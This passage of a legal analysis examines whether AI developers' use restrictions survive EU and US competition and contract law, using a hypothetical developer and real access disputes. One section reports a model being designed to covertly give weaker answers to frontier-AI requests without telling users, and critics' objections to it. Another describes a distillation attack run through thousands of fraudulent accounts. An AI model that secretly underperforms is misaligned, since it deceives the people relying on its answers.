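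Under the current guidelines, Tarnwick may stop the three resellers from seeking out customers beyond the 300 teams until June. The 2010 guidelines let suppliers protect markets that a new product had not yet reached. In 2022 the European Commission added "customer groups", which suits a release to vetted users much better because the teams may be spread across the whole EU.

However, the guidelines mention only active sales. If a hospital hears about the model in March and asks a reseller for access, Tarnwick cannot use this example to forbid the sale. The European Commission's block exemption regulation even counts a reply to a private invitation to tender as a passive sale. This is a serious gap for safety, because a criminal who wants the model will ask a reseller for it without being approached first.

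The European Commission's 2010 guidelines generally allowed a supplier to stop other distributors from making passive sales into a new market for two years if the distributor there had to invest heavily to create demand. The aim was to let that distributor recover its investment, so the rule offers little support for a ban meant to protect the public. The current guidelines also do not include this case among their examples of justified hardcore restrictions.

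The restriction must end when the introductory period does, so Tarnwick should set the end date in advance and be able to explain it, for instance by showing how long software makers usually take to fix the flaws that the first users report. Clause 4 has no end date, so it does not qualify.

If Tarnwick has to keep everyone else out until June, it can sell the new model itself during the first stage and bring in resellers afterward. Article 101 does not cover that decision, because Tarnwick makes it alone. Tarnwick would lose some early sales but have full control over who gets access.

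### Choosing resellers by a fixed standard

Selective distribution controls who may sell the model. If Tarnwick uses only quality standards, the system can fall outside Article 101 altogether, whatever its market share. The conditions come from *Metro* (1977), a case about a German television maker that supplied only specialist dealers. The European Commission summarizes them as follows:

- The product must need such a system to preserve its quality and "ensure its proper use".
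- The supplier must choose resellers by objective standards of quality that it sets uniformly and applies without discrimination.
- The standards must not go beyond what is necessary.

The courts have accepted the first condition for high-technology products and for luxury goods whose makers wanted to protect their exclusive image. A powerful AI model has at least as strong a case as luxury goods do. It is less certain that "proper use" includes preventing harm to strangers, since the phrase may only mean that buyers should be able to use the product correctly. Tarnwick should therefore also show that screening preserves the quality of its service, for example because abuse by one customer can interrupt the service for others.

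To meet the second condition, Tarnwick could turn clause 3 into an admission standard. Every reseller of open-ended access would have to verify identities, review alerts within a day and name a person responsible for both. Makers of narrow products such as the claims program could meet a lighter standard, provided it is the same for everyone selling products of similar risk. Tarnwick would also have to apply the standards honestly. The electronics company AEG lost a case in 1983 because it had kept out dealers who met its criteria but might have cut prices.

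The third condition applies to each clause separately. A rule requiring every reseller to employ ten security analysts would probably fail, because it would exclude small firms that can monitor a few hundred customers with one analyst and good software.

If Tarnwick fails this test, the block exemption can still cover its system below the 30 percent ceiling, even if the standards do not suit the product and Tarnwick does not publish them. A leading developer above the ceiling has to consider whether its competitors also use selective systems. The Commission sees little risk if such systems cover no more than half of the market. It becomes concerned when they cover more than half and all five of the largest suppliers use them, especially if their standards shut out cheaper types of reseller.

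Even if Tarnwick passed the *Metro* test, it could not choose the final customers, because that would be a hardcore restriction, which the Commission treats as disproportionate. Tarnwick therefore could not stop a reseller that met every standard from supplying an army.

The rules on wholesalers give Tarnwick a little more control. A supplier may forbid wholesalers to sell to end users, and the European Commission explained in 2010 that a supplier may also let them sell to some end users, such as large ones, but not others. Tarnwick could therefore limit a cloud distributor to supplying wrappers, sell direct access to end users itself, and refuse to sell that access to an army. But the exception exists to keep wholesale and retail trade separate. If the distributor could serve everyone except the groups in Schedule C, an authority would probably treat the restriction as a disguised ban on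 those customers.

The same guidelines allowed suppliers to cap how much one end user may buy, to catch unauthorized resellers posing as customers. For model access, an equivalent rule would limit requests from one account. This could help Tarnwick find an account that secretly serves hundreds of strangers, without excluding any group of buyers.

A maker of surveillance software that only uses the model to write its own code is an end user. If it builds the model into spyware and sells the result, it looks more like an unauthorized reseller, though it could argue that it is selling its own product and the model is only a component. The guidelines do not clearly settle this.

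### Weighing safety under Article 101(3)

If a restriction falls within the ban, Tarnwick can still try to prove that it meets the four conditions of Article 101(3). Tarnwick must show that benefits are likely, that the hardcore restriction itself produces them, and that the restriction meets the other conditions. The Commission weighs the harm to competition only after Tarnwick has shown this, and then makes its final assessment. EU law presumes that consumers get a fair share of the benefit if an agreement is below the 30 percent ceiling and has no hardcore restrictions, but Tarnwick loses that presumption because of Clause 4.

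The relevant consumers are the direct and indirect users of the product, including businesses. In the Commission's view, the restriction's benefits must at least make up for the harm it does to these users. A stranger does not count as a consumer merely because the clause helped keep their computer safe. Tarnwick faces a similar problem in an American court, but EU law offers a partial way around it.

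In its 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors, the Commission accepts some "collective benefits", which reach society as a whole. The consumers who pay for a restriction must substantially overlap with the people who benefit from it, or belong to that group, and their own share of the benefit must be large enough to compensate them. For example, drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air.

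For clause 3, the calculation might compare what the checks cost customers with the losses they spare those same customers. In the earlier example, the checks raised the price by $20, or $20,000 across 1,000 customers, and prevented break-ins that would have cost the victims $200,000. If the customers would have suffered a tenth of those losses, they save $20,000, which offsets the higher price, and the condition is met. If they would have suffered only a hundredth, they save $2,000, and Tarnwick has to find another $18,000 of benefit to them, perhaps in the value they place on a trustworthy supplier. The argument therefore works best for a model whose customers are frequent targets, such as banks and hospitals.

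The Commission developed this approach mainly for environmental agreements. Its guidelines on vertical agreements apply the ordinary conditions to agreements that pursue sustainability, but they also mention agreements that contribute to a "digital and resilient Single Market". The Commission accepts that resilience benefits may count as efficiencies in some circumstances. Preventing attacks on hospitals and power companies is a natural example of resilience, though the guidelines do not mention it.

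Clause 4 is unlikely to pass this test. An army that wants model access is also a consumer, and the clause leaves it with fewer sellers or none. The clause may benefit other customers, but Tarnwick would have to show that they would otherwise stay away and that published conditions for approval would not work as well. Tarnwick would have a better chance with a narrower clause that excluded only surveillance companies whose products have repeatedly been found on journalists' phones. It would need good evidence of those cases and would have to refuse the same companies itself. Even then, the clause would be unlikely to qualify, like any hardcore restriction.

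### Does the AI Act supply the missing public rule?

If the law required developers to exclude certain customers, Tarnwick could rely on objective necessity and would not have to prove any of this. The most likely source of such a requirement is the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adopted in 2024. It places its heaviest duties on the providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit.

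Article 25 determines who has those duties when a system changes hands. Suppose Tarnwick sells a general chatbot and a software firm turns it into a tool that ranks job applicants. The firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and Tarnwick has to help it comply. Tarnwick avoids that duty if it has "clearly specified" that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

The Act therefore provides for developers to exclude uses and gives the exclusion legal effect. But it neither requires the exclusion nor exempts it from competition law. It also concerns what someone does with a system, so it lends some support to clause 2 but none to clause 4. Banning high-risk uses also spares developers work under the Act, which gives them a reason for the ban that has little to do with safety. A developer that forbade its resellers to build hiring tools while selling its own could not defend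 itself by citing Article 25.

The 2026 amendments made such exclusions more valuable. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) spells out what the original provider must supply, including technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. It also makes providers that fail to do so liable to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover under the Act. Providers that had excluded high-risk use were already exempt from handing over documentation, and the new text expressly exempts them from cooperating as well.

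The amendments limit this escape in one respect. Anyone who supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the supplier will give, and the new wording lists AI models among those components. This duty has no exception for suppliers whose standard terms exclude high-risk use, so a developer that knowingly supplies a model for a hiring tool could not avoid it by relying on those terms. Article 25 will apply from December 2027 to most listed uses, such as hiring, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

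Another part of the Act, Article 53, deals with use terms directly. It requires a company that provides a general-purpose model to give firms that build on it certain information, including the acceptable use policies that apply. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the 2026 amendments did not change it. Tarnwick must therefore tell wrappers about Schedule B, but the Act does not prescribe what Schedule B should contain, so a policy that banned nothing would satisfy Article 53 as long as the developer disclosed it.

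The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models give legal effect to an even broader exclusion. If a developer clearly and unequivocally excludes its model from the EU market, but another firm builds the model into a system and sells it there, that other firm takes on the duties of the model's provider. This rule determines who must comply with the AI Act, but it does not help a developer that sells in the EU and wants its resellers there to refuse particular customers.

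The nearest thing to a public ban is in the amended Article 5 and took effect on December 2, 2026. It prohibits marketing or using an AI system intended to produce sexual material about children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also prohibits marketing a system that foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Union lists "usage restrictions" and "abuse detection mechanisms" among the possible safeguards. For this kind of material, clauses 2 and 3 help Tarnwick and the makers of wrappers comply with a binding rule. If someone argued that those parts of the contract were hardcore restrictions, Tarnwick would have a good claim of objective necessity.

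The AI Act does not support Clause 4 in the same way. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it contains no rule on selling to armies or intelligence agencies. It forbids some surveillance practices, such as building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet, but not sales to the companies that make surveillance software. Tarnwick can ban those practices in Schedule B, where the ban would apply to every customer.

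## When does a safety term unlawfully shut out rivals?

Clause 5 bans resellers from using Tarnwick's model or its outputs to build competing products, or from helping others do so. This can prevent new competitors to Tarnwick from entering the market. Developers say terms like this also keep people safe.

### What no-competing-use terms cover

OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' outputs "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", according to Brookings. Google forbids them to use its services to develop competing models. Google's ban covers a programmer who asks Gemini to fix the training code for a rival chatbot, even if the chatbot is never trained on anything Gemini wrote.

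Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* contain a wider ban, on using the service "to build a competing product or service", of which a competing model is only one example. Cursor, a coding program, ran largely on Anthropic's models when Anthropic launched its own coding program, Claude Code, in February 2025. Brookings points out that Anthropic could now decide that Cursor is breaking the terms. A wrapper can therefore fall under the ban without changing anything, when its supplier enters the same market. Tarnwick's clause 5 is just as broad.

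The ban also applies to customers who buy through another firm. It appeared in an older version of Anthropic's terms for Bedrock, and it appears in the copy of Anthropic's terms that Carahsoft gives to government customers.

Anthropic applies the ban less strictly when customers train models on its outputs. In *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, it allows them to train summarization tools, search tools and other models that do not compete with its own, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended text. The maker of our claims program could therefore train a small summarizer on Claude's answers.

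### The access cut-offs of 2025 and 2026

Windsurf sold a coding program that relied on Claude. In 2025, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of its direct access to Claude. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting customers. Windsurf complained that it had received less than five days' notice and had been willing to pay for full capacity. Brookings adds that Anthropic was then starting to sell Claude Code to the same customers. Windsurf got Claude back after OpenAI's purchase fell through and another startup, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July.

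In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Before launching GPT-5, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with OpenAI's own models in coding, writing and safety. Anthropic treated this as a breach of its terms, though it said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard in the industry, and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

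xAI lost access in January 2026. Its programmers had been using Claude through Cursor while they developed xAI's own models, so Anthropic enforced its ban against a customer's customer. A co-founder of xAI told staff that the loss would hurt productivity but push the company to build its own coding tools.

Anthropic gave commercial reasons in these three cases, but it gave a safety reason in June 2026, when it restricted the model itself. It had designed Claude Fable 5 to give weaker answers, without telling the user, to requests about building frontier models, such as work on training infrastructure. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. After a day of protest, the company apologized and promised to make the limits visible, but did not promise to remove them.

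*AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an article bylined to ChatGPT, reports that Anthropic went further in November by limiting how much Fable 5.2 improved during training at the skills that would most directly speed up frontier AI development. If this is true, the limit is part of the product, and no customer can avoid it by signing a different contract.

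### Do copied models put people at risk?

The main safety argument concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The developers allegedly reached Claude through services that resell access without permission, one of which ran over 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic argues that a copied model gains Claude's abilities but probably not its safeguards, so criminals and hostile governments could use it for work that Claude would refuse.

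This argument is clearly right that a copy cannot include the developer's filters and monitoring, because they run on the developer's servers. But Anthropic did not publish tests showing how the three companies' models respond to dangerous requests. The argument also covers only careless copiers, while a competitor that trained on Claude's outputs and added equally good safeguards would still break the terms.

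Anthropic's exception for non-competing models has a similar problem. A summarizer trained on Claude's outputs loses the same safeguards as a chatbot trained on them, but it is much less dangerous, so the exception usually makes sense for safety. However, the exception could also cover a specialized model for designing toxins, which might not compete with anything Anthropic sells. Only the separate list of banned uses would prevent that. On the same help page, Anthropic also gives a commercial reason for the restriction, saying that customers who train rivals are using its investment to build direct competitors.

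For Fable 5, Anthropic made a different argument. It pointed to the ability of recent models "to accelerate their own development", in a system card passage quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). It also said that its terms already forbade building competing models, and that with the hidden limits it would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". On this view, the danger is the speed of AI progress, whoever builds the models.

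Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, replied that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research while holding others back, so the frontier would advance anyway and power would become more concentrated. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the claim that developers use safety to justify monopoly. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the company "anti-science". But in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he accepted Anthropic's visible filters for cybersecurity and biology as consistent with its principles, even though they frustrated users. Howard's objection is the strongest. If faster AI research is the hazard, Anthropic's own research adds to it, and the company would have to show that it does the same work more safely than others.

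### Refusing to sell

An American court would treat the Windsurf cut-off and clause 5 differently, because the cut-off is a refusal to sell and the clause is a promise. A developer's own refusal to sell can breach only section 2 of the Sherman Act, which covers monopolies and attempts to monopolize. The Ninth Circuit has said that a market share below 50 percent is normally too small for monopoly power, though 44 percent can be enough for an attempt if newcomers face high barriers. A developer with 40 percent of its market would probably escape liability under section 2 because of its share alone.

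Even a monopolist may usually refuse to deal with its competitors. The leading case is *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A federal statute required Verizon, the local telephone company in New York, to share its network with competitors, and regulators made it pay for filling their orders badly. A law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T then sued Verizon under section 2. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law itself did not require Verizon to help AT&T. The Court reasoned that companies would have less reason to build things if they had to share them. Judges would also have to set prices and terms of supply, a job they are poorly suited to, and competitors forced to negotiate with each other might start to collude.

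The Court left room for an exception based on *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen had long sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement, then refused to sell its competitor lift tickets even at full retail price. The jury could infer that it was giving up money to hurt the smaller company. In *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), the Ninth Circuit kept this exception narrow. It applies only if the supplier ended a voluntary and profitable relationship, still sells the product to similar customers, and had no conceivable reason except to gain later by excluding competition.

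Windsurf could have met the first two conditions but probably not the third. Anthropic had a plausible reason not to supply a company that OpenAI was about to own, and a shortage of computing power is another plausible reason. Brookings also concludes that current American law gives customers little protection. It favors the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's proposal for a new rule against unreasonable discrimination by developers between similar customers. But it doubts that cut-offs do much damage while customers can switch models.

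### Selling on condition that the buyer does not compete

A supplier takes a greater legal risk when it sells only to buyers who help it against a competitor. The only daily newspaper in Lorain, Ohio, refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a new radio station. The newspaper argued that it could choose its customers, but in *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951) the Supreme Court held that the newspaper could not use that freedom to destroy a competitor.

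The closest case about an API is *Todd Crowder, et al., v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2024), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In 2015, LinkedIn stopped giving outside programmers general access to its APIs and limited access to partners that applied and registered. Paying subscribers alleged that these partners had to promise not to compete with LinkedIn, and that the lack of competition made subscriptions more expensive. Judge Haywood Gilliam allowed the case to continue. He reasoned that LinkedIn was allegedly giving valuable data to the companies best placed to challenge it, in return for a promise to stay out of its market.

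This was a ruling on the complaint, and the evidence was thin. The subscribers relied on a 2019 blog post about an agreement that, according to LinkedIn, the blogger had never seen. Gilliam added in a footnote that the agreements LinkedIn had since produced did not seem to contain an outright promise not to compete.

Law360's *Crowder et al v. LinkedIn Corporation* reports that under the proposed settlement, LinkedIn would have stopped requiring rivals to promise not to use its data for a competing professional network. Clause 5 is the same kind of promise, because it limits what a company builds with the supplier's product but lets the company compete without it. In December 2025, Gilliam refused to approve the settlement. Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn, Plaintiffs Denied Settlement in Monopolization Lawsuit* (2025) reports that he found "several obvious deficiencies", including a three-year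 limit on LinkedIn's commitments. He did not decide whether the promise LinkedIn required of rivals is lawful.

By contrast, hiQ Labs, a startup that analyzed public profiles for employers, complained only of losing access to LinkedIn's data. A different judge in the same court dismissed its antitrust claims in 2020, according to A&O Shearman's *Tech Startup’s Antitrust Claims Against Professional Networking Site* (2020).

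Since clause 5 is an agreement, a reseller can also challenge it under section 1, which requires market power but not a monopoly. Tarnwick's best defense would be that the clause protects investment. Suppose it spends $1 billion on training a model and expects to earn $1.3 billion from it, after running costs, before the model becomes obsolete. A competitor then copies most of the model's ability for $50 million and undercuts it, so Tarnwick earns only $700 million, $300 million less than it spent. If Tarnwick had foreseen this, it would not have trained the model. A ban on copying therefore supports competition between developers, the kind of competition American courts value most.

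This defense does not cover all of clause 5. Suppose Alder sells a claims program built on Tarnwick's model, and Tarnwick then launches its own. Alder has paid for every request and copied nothing. If Tarnwick uses clause 5 to cut Alder off, insurers lose a choice and Tarnwick's investment in the model is no safer. A ban limited to training on outputs is an obvious less restrictive alternative, because it would give Tarnwick the protection it can justify.

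The hardest case is xAI's, where a competitor uses the model for everyday programming. When AI writes much of a software company's code, a ban on using the best coding model to build rival products can slow a competitor considerably. But the competitor can use other models, and a developer can reasonably object to helping a direct rival improve. I expect this part of clause 5 to survive unless the alternatives are much worse.

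### How drug makers kept samples from competitors

American courts have already dealt with drug safety controls that also keep out competitors. A company that wants to sell a generic drug has to show that its copy works in the body as the original does. It needs samples of the original for the tests, often several thousand tablets, and the original maker controls the supply. For some dangerous drugs, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires restricted distribution, for example by letting only certified pharmacies dispense them. These restrictions can also keep samples from generic makers.

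Thalidomide treats a complication of leprosy and some cancers but causes severe birth defects, so Celgene sold it only through a strictly controlled program. Mylan, a generic drug maker, asked for samples to test and said that the FDA had accepted its safety plan, but Celgene did not supply them. Mylan sued in 2014, the judge let its monopolization claim go ahead, and the companies settled in 2019. The drug's danger justified the controls on sales to patients, but it did not explain why a laboratory with an approved safety plan could not have samples.

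The seller of Daraprim had no such excuse for restricting distribution. The drug, which treats toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection that can kill people with weak immune systems, had been on sale since 1953, and the FDA did not require restricted distribution. In 2015 a company later named Vyera, run by Martin Shkreli, bought the American rights and raised the price from $17.50 to $750 a tablet. Its contracts barred distributors and pharmacies from selling to generic makers and limited how many bottles one customer could buy. Vyera also made exclusive supply deals with two producers of the active ingredient and paid distributors to withhold sales data that would have shown competitors the size of the market.

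The FTC and seven states sued in 2020. Vyera and its parent company settled for up to $40 million and agreed to make the drug available to potential generic competitors. Shkreli went to trial, and in January 2022 Judge Denise Cote found that he had violated Sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act and had delayed generic competition by at least eighteen months. She banned him from the pharmaceutical industry for life and ordered him to pay $64.6 million. An appeals court upheld the judgment in 2024. A company may usually refuse to sell to a competitor, but that rule did not protect Shkreli because the plaintiffs had challenged contracts with distributors and suppliers.

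Lawsuits like these take years, so in 2019 Congress passed the CREATES Act. A generic maker that asks for samples on commercially reasonable terms and does not receive them within 31 days can sue for an order requiring the seller to supply them. If the FDA restricts the drug's distribution, the generic maker first needs the agency's authorization, which depends on protections for the people in the generic maker's tests. The court can also award the generic maker its legal costs and a penalty of up to the seller's revenue from the drug during the delay. The Act protects the seller from liability if the generic maker handles the samples carelessly.

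The analogy supports clause 5 in one way, because Congress has treated medicines and AI models differently. It wants companies to copy medicines once patents expire, and it designed the approval system around copies. It has passed no comparable law for AI models, so a developer has more freedom than Vyera to protect its product from imitation. But the analogy counts against a developer that relies on safety. For dangerous medicines, Congress had a public agency check a competitor's precautions rather than accept that competitors must be denied the product. No agency does this for models, and Tarnwick could not expect a court to trust its own decision as it would trust the FDA's.

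### Dominant developers in the EU

Under Article 102, which covers abuse of a dominant position, the EU courts presume dominance at a market share of 50 percent and can find it at lower shares. A dominant company has more duties toward its competitors than an American monopolist does, and it must justify conduct that appears to exclude them.

The EU's highest court widened those duties in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's screen. Enel launched JuicePass, an app for finding charging stations, in 2018 and asked Google to make it work with Android Auto. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it more than €102 million, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that a dominant undertaking’s refusal to ensure that its platform* (2025). Under an older rule, a dominant company had to share something it owned only if competitors could not do without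 it. Clifford Chance's *EU's Highest Court in Android Auto* (2025) explains that the court did not apply that condition here because Google had built the platform for other companies to use.

Google could still refuse for a good reason. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU accepted a refusal where connecting the app would compromise "the security or integrity of the platform". Taylor Wessing (2025) adds that technical difficulty can justify a refusal, and that a platform's owner may ask for reasonable payment if the work is expensive. Failing to answer the request may indicate that the owner has no justification.

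A model's API is also meant for other companies to use, so a dominant developer could not safely assume that its duty to supply covers only firms with no alternative. The security defense would help it refuse a wrapper whose customers attack its servers. The defense fits clause 5 less well, because the danger of distillation comes from someone else's model outside the developer's platform. That is closer to *Hilti*, where the court told a dominant company not to police its competitors' products.

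The Commission is now applying Article 102 to the terms of an API that AI companies use, although the supplier, Meta, is dominant in messaging. On October 15, 2025, Meta changed its terms to bar businesses that connect to WhatsApp from offering general-purpose AI assistants there from January 2026, which left only Meta's own assistant. Italy's competition authority ordered interim measures in December 2025 (European Commission, *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures*, 2026). In March 2026, Meta let competitors back in for a fee.

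On June 9, 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival AI chatbots on the earlier terms. The Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) states that Meta appeared to have closed something "developed for and previously open to third parties", and that its fee appeared to work as a ban. Ribera (2026) said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that Meta had given "no convincing justification". MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that Meta had cited technical pressures and argued that competitors did not need WhatsApp. Chan (2026) reports in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that Meta also complained that the order let OpenAI and other very large companies use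 a paid service for free.

The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. Meta's law firm, Slaughter and May, says Meta appealed to the General Court in August. As of early December the court appears not to have ruled, and the Commission has not reached a final decision. The order therefore reflects the Commission's initial suspicions, formed in a fast procedure it has used only twice under the current rules. It is still a warning to developers that change their terms after others have built on them. If Tarnwick became dominant, a ban that customers had accepted from the start would be safer than one introduced on the day it launched a competing product.

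Clause 5 is also an agreement, so Article 101 applies even to a developer that isn't dominant. One rule in the Commission's guidelines on vertical agreements helps Tarnwick. A supplier of components may forbid a buyer to resell them to customers who would use them to make the same type of goods as the supplier. For example, a camera maker that sells lenses to a phone company may stop it from reselling the lenses to other camera makers, even if those camera makers ask to buy them.

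By analogy, Tarnwick could forbid Alder to pass access on to a company that trains rival models, which would cover much of the ban on helping others. But the rule is about goods, and access to a model is probably a service, so Tarnwick cannot be sure the rule applies. The rule also doesn't let the camera maker stop the phone company from making its own cameras. The block exemption covers a promise not to make competing products only for up to five years, and Clause 5 has no end date. Tarnwick would say that the clause limits only how Alder builds such products. That is a fair answer for a ban on training, but a poor one if Alder's whole business runs on Tarnwick's model.

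### Telling a safety term from a pretext

A judge who suspects a pretext will probably ask how the developer treats its own products. A developer that bars wrappers from selling a security tool, but sells the same tool itself with fewer checks, will struggle to argue that the tool is dangerous. Equal treatment does not always require identical rules, since Tarnwick may know more about its model than Alder does and may have better staff to supervise risky work. But Tarnwick should then be able to name its precautions and let any reseller that takes them do the same work.

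The term should also name the hazard, as Anthropic's ban on weapons work does but its ban on competing products does not. Under clause 5, a careful competitor breaks the contract but a careless company in another business does not, so a breach depends more on competition than on danger. Tarnwick could instead forbid anyone to train a model on its outputs unless the new model refuses the uses in Schedule B at least as reliably as Tarnwick's own. It could keep a separate ban on copying and defend that openly as protection for its investment, because a true commercial reason will do better in court than a safety reason the judge does not believe.

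Evidence matters most when the developer collected it before imposing the term, which Hilti had not done. Suppose Tarnwick puts 500 dangerous requests to three models. Its own model answers 5, a cheap copy answers 300, and a competitor's model, trained on the same outputs but with proper safeguards, answers 6. The results would justify keeping out the company behind the cheap copy, but they would also show that banning the careful competitor has little to do with safety. If Tarnwick first raises a danger in claims programs in the week it launches its own, a judge may also treat the timing as evidence that safety was not the real reason for the term.

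Finally, the customer needs a way to object. Anthropic's verification programs for security researchers and life scientists suggest that its limits in those fields depend on who can be trusted with dangerous work. Anthropic also allows competing uses if it approves them, but its terms set no standard for approval. An appeal does little good if the developer's sales staff decide it, or if the decision comes after the customer has gone out of business. Tarnwick could promise written reasons and an answer within 31 days, the period Congress chose for drug samples, and let an outside expert review refusals. The first version of Fable 5's limits failed this test because researchers couldn't appeal limits they didn't know were being applied.

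## Can use terms bind customers who never dealt with the developer?

A use term can comply with competition law and still fail to bind the person who misuses the model. Contracts normally bind only the people who make them, and the insurer that buys Alder's claims program has had no contact with Tarnwick. Tarnwick addresses this problem with Clause 2, which requires each firm to impose the same bans on the next.

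### Clause 2 on its way to the clerk

At the top of the chain, Tarnwick and a cloud distributor sign a contract that lawyers on both sides have read. If the distributor lets someone use the model to write malware, Tarnwick can sue for breach.

The distributor's contract with Alder usually depends on a click. American courts ask whether a customer had reasonable notice of the terms and did something to accept them. According to Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, the Ninth Circuit enforces online contracts when customers must click to agree to the terms, but not when the terms are only available through a link somewhere on the site. Many sign-in pages fall in between, because they state that anyone who continues accepts the terms but don't ask for a separate agreement. Users rarely read terms, as Davidson and colleagues note, but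 a customer who clicked to accept them is normally bound anyway.

A developer that treats use of its model as acceptance of its terms should make sure that customers see those terms first. In 2024 a federal judge held that Meta's terms did not cover a company that had collected public Facebook and Instagram posts without logging in. A chatbot developer's terms could likewise fail to cover visitors who use the chatbot without an account.

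If Alder's contract with the insurer includes the bans in Schedule B, the insurer owes Alder a duty to respect them. If the contract leaves them out, the insurer hasn't promised to respect them, and Tarnwick's complaint is against whichever firm promised to pass them on. Alder could also link to Tarnwick's policy, which is usually enough between businesses if the contract clearly identifies the document. But a customer that has to follow three links to find the bans can more easily argue that it never had fair notice of them. EU competition law limits how far down a supply chain a supplier may impose restrictions on customers, but those limits probably don't cover a ban on uses.

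The insurer's clerk has promised nothing to Alder or Tarnwick. The insurer is responsible for what its staff do with the program, and it can discipline a clerk who breaks its rules.

| Contract | What creates the duty | Who can sue for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Tarnwick and the cloud distributor | A signed contract | Tarnwick |
| The distributor and Alder | A click on terms that include Schedule B | The distributor, and Tarnwick if Alder also accepted Tarnwick's own terms |
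| Alder and the insurer | Alder's contract, if it includes Schedule B | Alder, and Tarnwick if the contract gives it that right |
| The insurer and its clerk | The rules of the job | The insurer |

The chain fails completely if a reseller hides where its answers come from. In September 2026, Anthropic accused Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to send their customers' prompts to Claude and pass off the replies as their own, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). If the accusation is true, those customers were using Claude without knowing it and cannot have agreed to Anthropic's terms.

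### Suing the customer directly

Tarnwick can get a direct claim against the insurer if Alder's contract with the insurer gives Tarnwick one. In most American states, an outsider may enforce a contract that the parties intended to benefit it, and English law has had a similar rule since 1999. Apple requires app makers in its app store to name Apple as a beneficiary of their contracts with users. Tarnwick could add a sentence to clause 2 requiring every reseller to name Tarnwick in the same way. The owner of a hacked computer would probably not have such a claim, because courts usually require more than proof that a promise would have protected the person suing.

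A developer can sue someone for inducing a breach of contract even if that person never agreed to its terms. Dr. Miles brought such a claim against the wholesaler John D. Park & Sons, and lost because the dealers' promises were invalid. Tarnwick would have to show that an outsider knew about a valid contract and intentionally caused a breach, and that Tarnwick suffered some loss as a result. It could win against a gang that paid Birch to open unchecked accounts for malware, but not against an insurer that had never heard of Tarnwick's terms.

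Even a good claim may not be worth much money. In the earlier example, one attacker cost the victims $200,000 and Tarnwick $20,000. Contract damages compensate the party that sues, so Tarnwick could recover its own $20,000, but not the victims' losses unless it had to compensate the victims. Tarnwick could set a fixed sum for each breach, as Dr. Miles did, but American courts refuse to enforce a sum that is a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss. A court order to stop the misuse may be worth more than damages if Tarnwick can find the person responsible and a court with power over them. Davidson and colleagues point out that xAI's terms send disputes to Texas and DeepSeek's to Hangzhou, China.

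### Henderson and Lemley's argument

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that developers could enforce many of their terms even against people who accepted them. A copyright owner can stop anyone from copying the work, including someone who never signed anything, but Henderson and Lemley argue that developers probably have no copyright in the things they most want to control. The US Copyright Office has so far taken the position that a model's output has no human author and therefore no copyright. The weights may be purely functional, which would also rule out copyright. Copyright probably does cover the software that runs a model, but users can replace that software.

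Without copyright, a developer has to rely on contract law, which is state law. The federal Copyright Act overrides, or "preempts", state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect, such as facts in a book. Otherwise a company could use a contract to restrict material that Congress left free for everyone to use.

Most courts ask whether the state claim requires proof of an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. They disagree about whether a promise counts as that element. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, enforced a license that came with a database of telephone listings and barred its commercial use. The court reasoned that a contract binds only its parties, whereas copyright binds everyone. Many courts follow that decision.

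The Second Circuit, in New York, is less willing to enforce such promises. Genius, a website where fans write out song lyrics, accused Google of copying the transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of contract. In 2022 the court held that copyright law preempted the claim, because Genius was trying to control copying.

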